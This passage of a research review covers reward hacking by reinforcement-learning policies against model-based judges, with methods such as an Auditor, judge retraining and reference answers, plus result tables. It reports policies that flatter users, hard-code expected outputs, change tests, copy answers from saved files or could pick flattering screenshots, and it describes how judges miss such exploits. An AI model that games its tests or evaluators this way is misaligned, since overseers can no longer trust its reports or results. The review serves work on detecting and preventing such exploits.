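To find examples of exploitation, the method compares each Hacker answer with a preferred and a rejected answer from the preference data. It calculates

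(1 − *C*) × *G*.

*G* is the Hacker's score minus the preferred answer's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. *C* is the cosine similarity between the direction in the activations from the rejected answer to the preferred one and the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, so *G* is 2. If *C* is 0.1, the result is 1.8, which is suspicious. If *C* is 0.9, the result is only 0.2, because the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred answer does.

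The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on

score × *A*^γ,

where *A* is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. At γ = 2, an estimate of 0.9 leaves 81% of the score and an estimate of 0.2 leaves 4%.

The table compares this with other remedies on Llama 3.1 8B. In the programming tasks, the policy could cheat by hard-coding expected outputs or changing the tests.

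| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Cheating in programs | Programs that pass held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| One reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble mean | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
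| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor reduced cheating the most, with almost no loss of helpfulness, but the policy still cheated nearly five times as often as before reinforcement learning. The cheating rates are uncertain because GPT-4 labelled the answers, and in a separate test on high-scoring answers, it distinguished genuine answers from exploits less clearly than the Auditor did.

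Beigi and colleagues argue that the frozen Auditor will stay reliable because it was trained against a policy that was learning to evade it. The new policy's results support this for the length of those runs. But the Auditor's output is now part of the reward, so further training could lead the policy to answers that the Auditor wrongly rates as genuine. The Auditor also transfers better to some exploits than to others. One trained only on sycophancy reduced needlessly long answers, cutting their average length from 347 to 178 tokens, compared with 162 for one trained on length. But it reduced cheating in programs only from 61.3% to 48.2%, compared with 19.6% for one trained on programs. The method also needs the judge's internal activations, which commercial chat models generally don't provide.

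*IR³* (2026) proposes splitting a learned reward into a legitimate part and a part associated with exploitation. Training can then drop the second part, subtract it, or increase the penalty on it whenever its average exceeds a limit. These methods protect only against exploits that the split assigns to the second part.

### Retraining the judge as the policy changes

A judge repaired once may still fail on answers the policy learns to produce later. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit, another soon replaced it.

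One response is to keep retraining the judge on the current policy's outputs, so that its training data change as the policy does. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate software through its graphical interface, reports that WebRL does this for web-browsing agents by training its reward model on the policy's trajectories. The survey still calls robustness under sustained optimization an open challenge.

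Retraining a judge on new outputs also requires reliable labels. If the judge labels its own training data, any exploit it accepts is labeled a success, and retraining reinforces the mistake. Labels from a similar model may have the same problem. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that policies and judges that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Human labels avoid this when people can recognize the exploit, but they bring back some of the cost the model judge was meant to save.

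A judge trained on new exploits can also stop detecting old ones, which the policy can then use again. Beigi and colleagues guard against this while training the Auditor by storing old Hacker answers that the Auditor failed to catch. They remove an answer only when the Auditor identifies it easily.

### Giving the judge better evidence

Sometimes the judge lacks the information it needs. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* cites work in which judges struggled to assess answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. A reference answer reduces this problem, because the judge only has to compare the policy's answer with the reference.

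When their judges had no reference answer, Wang's policies learned to produce fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. Lyu and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer, and a policy of similar size exploited none of them in three control runs. This comparison is only suggestive, because the problems and judges also differed. A judge with a reference answer can still accept "Thought process:", as Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run showed. Providing a reference answer also requires someone to know it.

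When judging software agents, the judge can gather its own evidence. The survey of GUI agents describes ProRe, in which one model breaks the evaluation into questions about the state of the environment and another acts in that environment to answer them. To check whether an agent has sent an email, ProRe could open the sent folder instead of relying on the agent's final message. The survey reports more precise rewards and better success rates, but each evaluation requires extra actions. SmartSnap instead trains the agent to capture screenshots that prove it completed the task. Judging then takes less work, but the policy has more control over the evidence and could learn to choose flattering screenshots.

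A record of an agent's actions can expose exploits that don't show in its result. Wahi's agents copied the expected answers from saved files. A judge that saw only the answers would have had no reason to reject them, but a log of opened files would have shown how the agents got them. The surrounding software has to write this log, because an agent that writes its own can learn to leave things out.

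Extra cameras could similarly help with robots. If a gripper only appears to touch an object because the two line up from the camera's position, a second view from the side would show the gap. A second camera wouldn't have helped with the drawers, because the robot opened the wrong one in full view.

Developers can also combine the judge with a programmatic check, and the result depends heavily on whether an answer must pass both or only one. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, a strict programmatic check accepts 70% and 2%, and their errors are independent. Accepting answers that pass either check lets through 97% of correct answers and 11.8% of wrong ones, while requiring both lets through 63% and 0.2%. *From Accuracy to Robustness* accepted answers that passed either check.

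Requiring both checks is safer but can reject too much, as happened with Luo and colleagues' rule against moving any unnamed object. Keyword checks on visual evidence made reward hacking slightly more common in Yao and colleagues' experiments.

### What works for robots and game agents

Most remedies that researchers have tested by training embodied agents change either the judge's input, by re-rendering frames or rewriting instructions, or the way its score becomes a reward. BiMI, goal-baseline regularization and *Motif*'s discount for repeated messages all change the reward.

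A more drastic option is to stop the policy from producing new behavior for the judge to score. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started with 2,500 recorded robot episodes, about half of them successful. Google's Gemini compared 10,000 pairs of short segments, using three frames from each, which took about 10 hours. The policy then learned directly from these preferences, with no further rollouts during training. It therefore can't search for new behavior that Gemini overrates, though it can still learn any consistent error in Gemini's choices.

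The table shows average success rates on four simulated tasks: opening a drawer, sweeping a puck into a hole, sliding a plate and opening a door.

| Training method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitating all recorded episodes | 51.9% |
| Reward from CLIP similarity | 59.5% |
| Reward model trained on a vision-language model's preferences | 61.7% |
| Learning directly from Gemini's preferences | 70.0% |
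| Learning directly from error-free preferences | 78.3% |

Gemini's preference labels and error-free ones gave similar results for the drawer and the plate. On the other two tasks, Gemini's labels lowered the success rate by 14 to 19 percentage points. Luu and colleagues measured success, not exploitation, so their results don't show whether the policy learned to repeat movements that Gemini overrated. The approach also needs recordings that already contain many successes, and a policy that never tries anything new is unlikely to find a better way to do the task.
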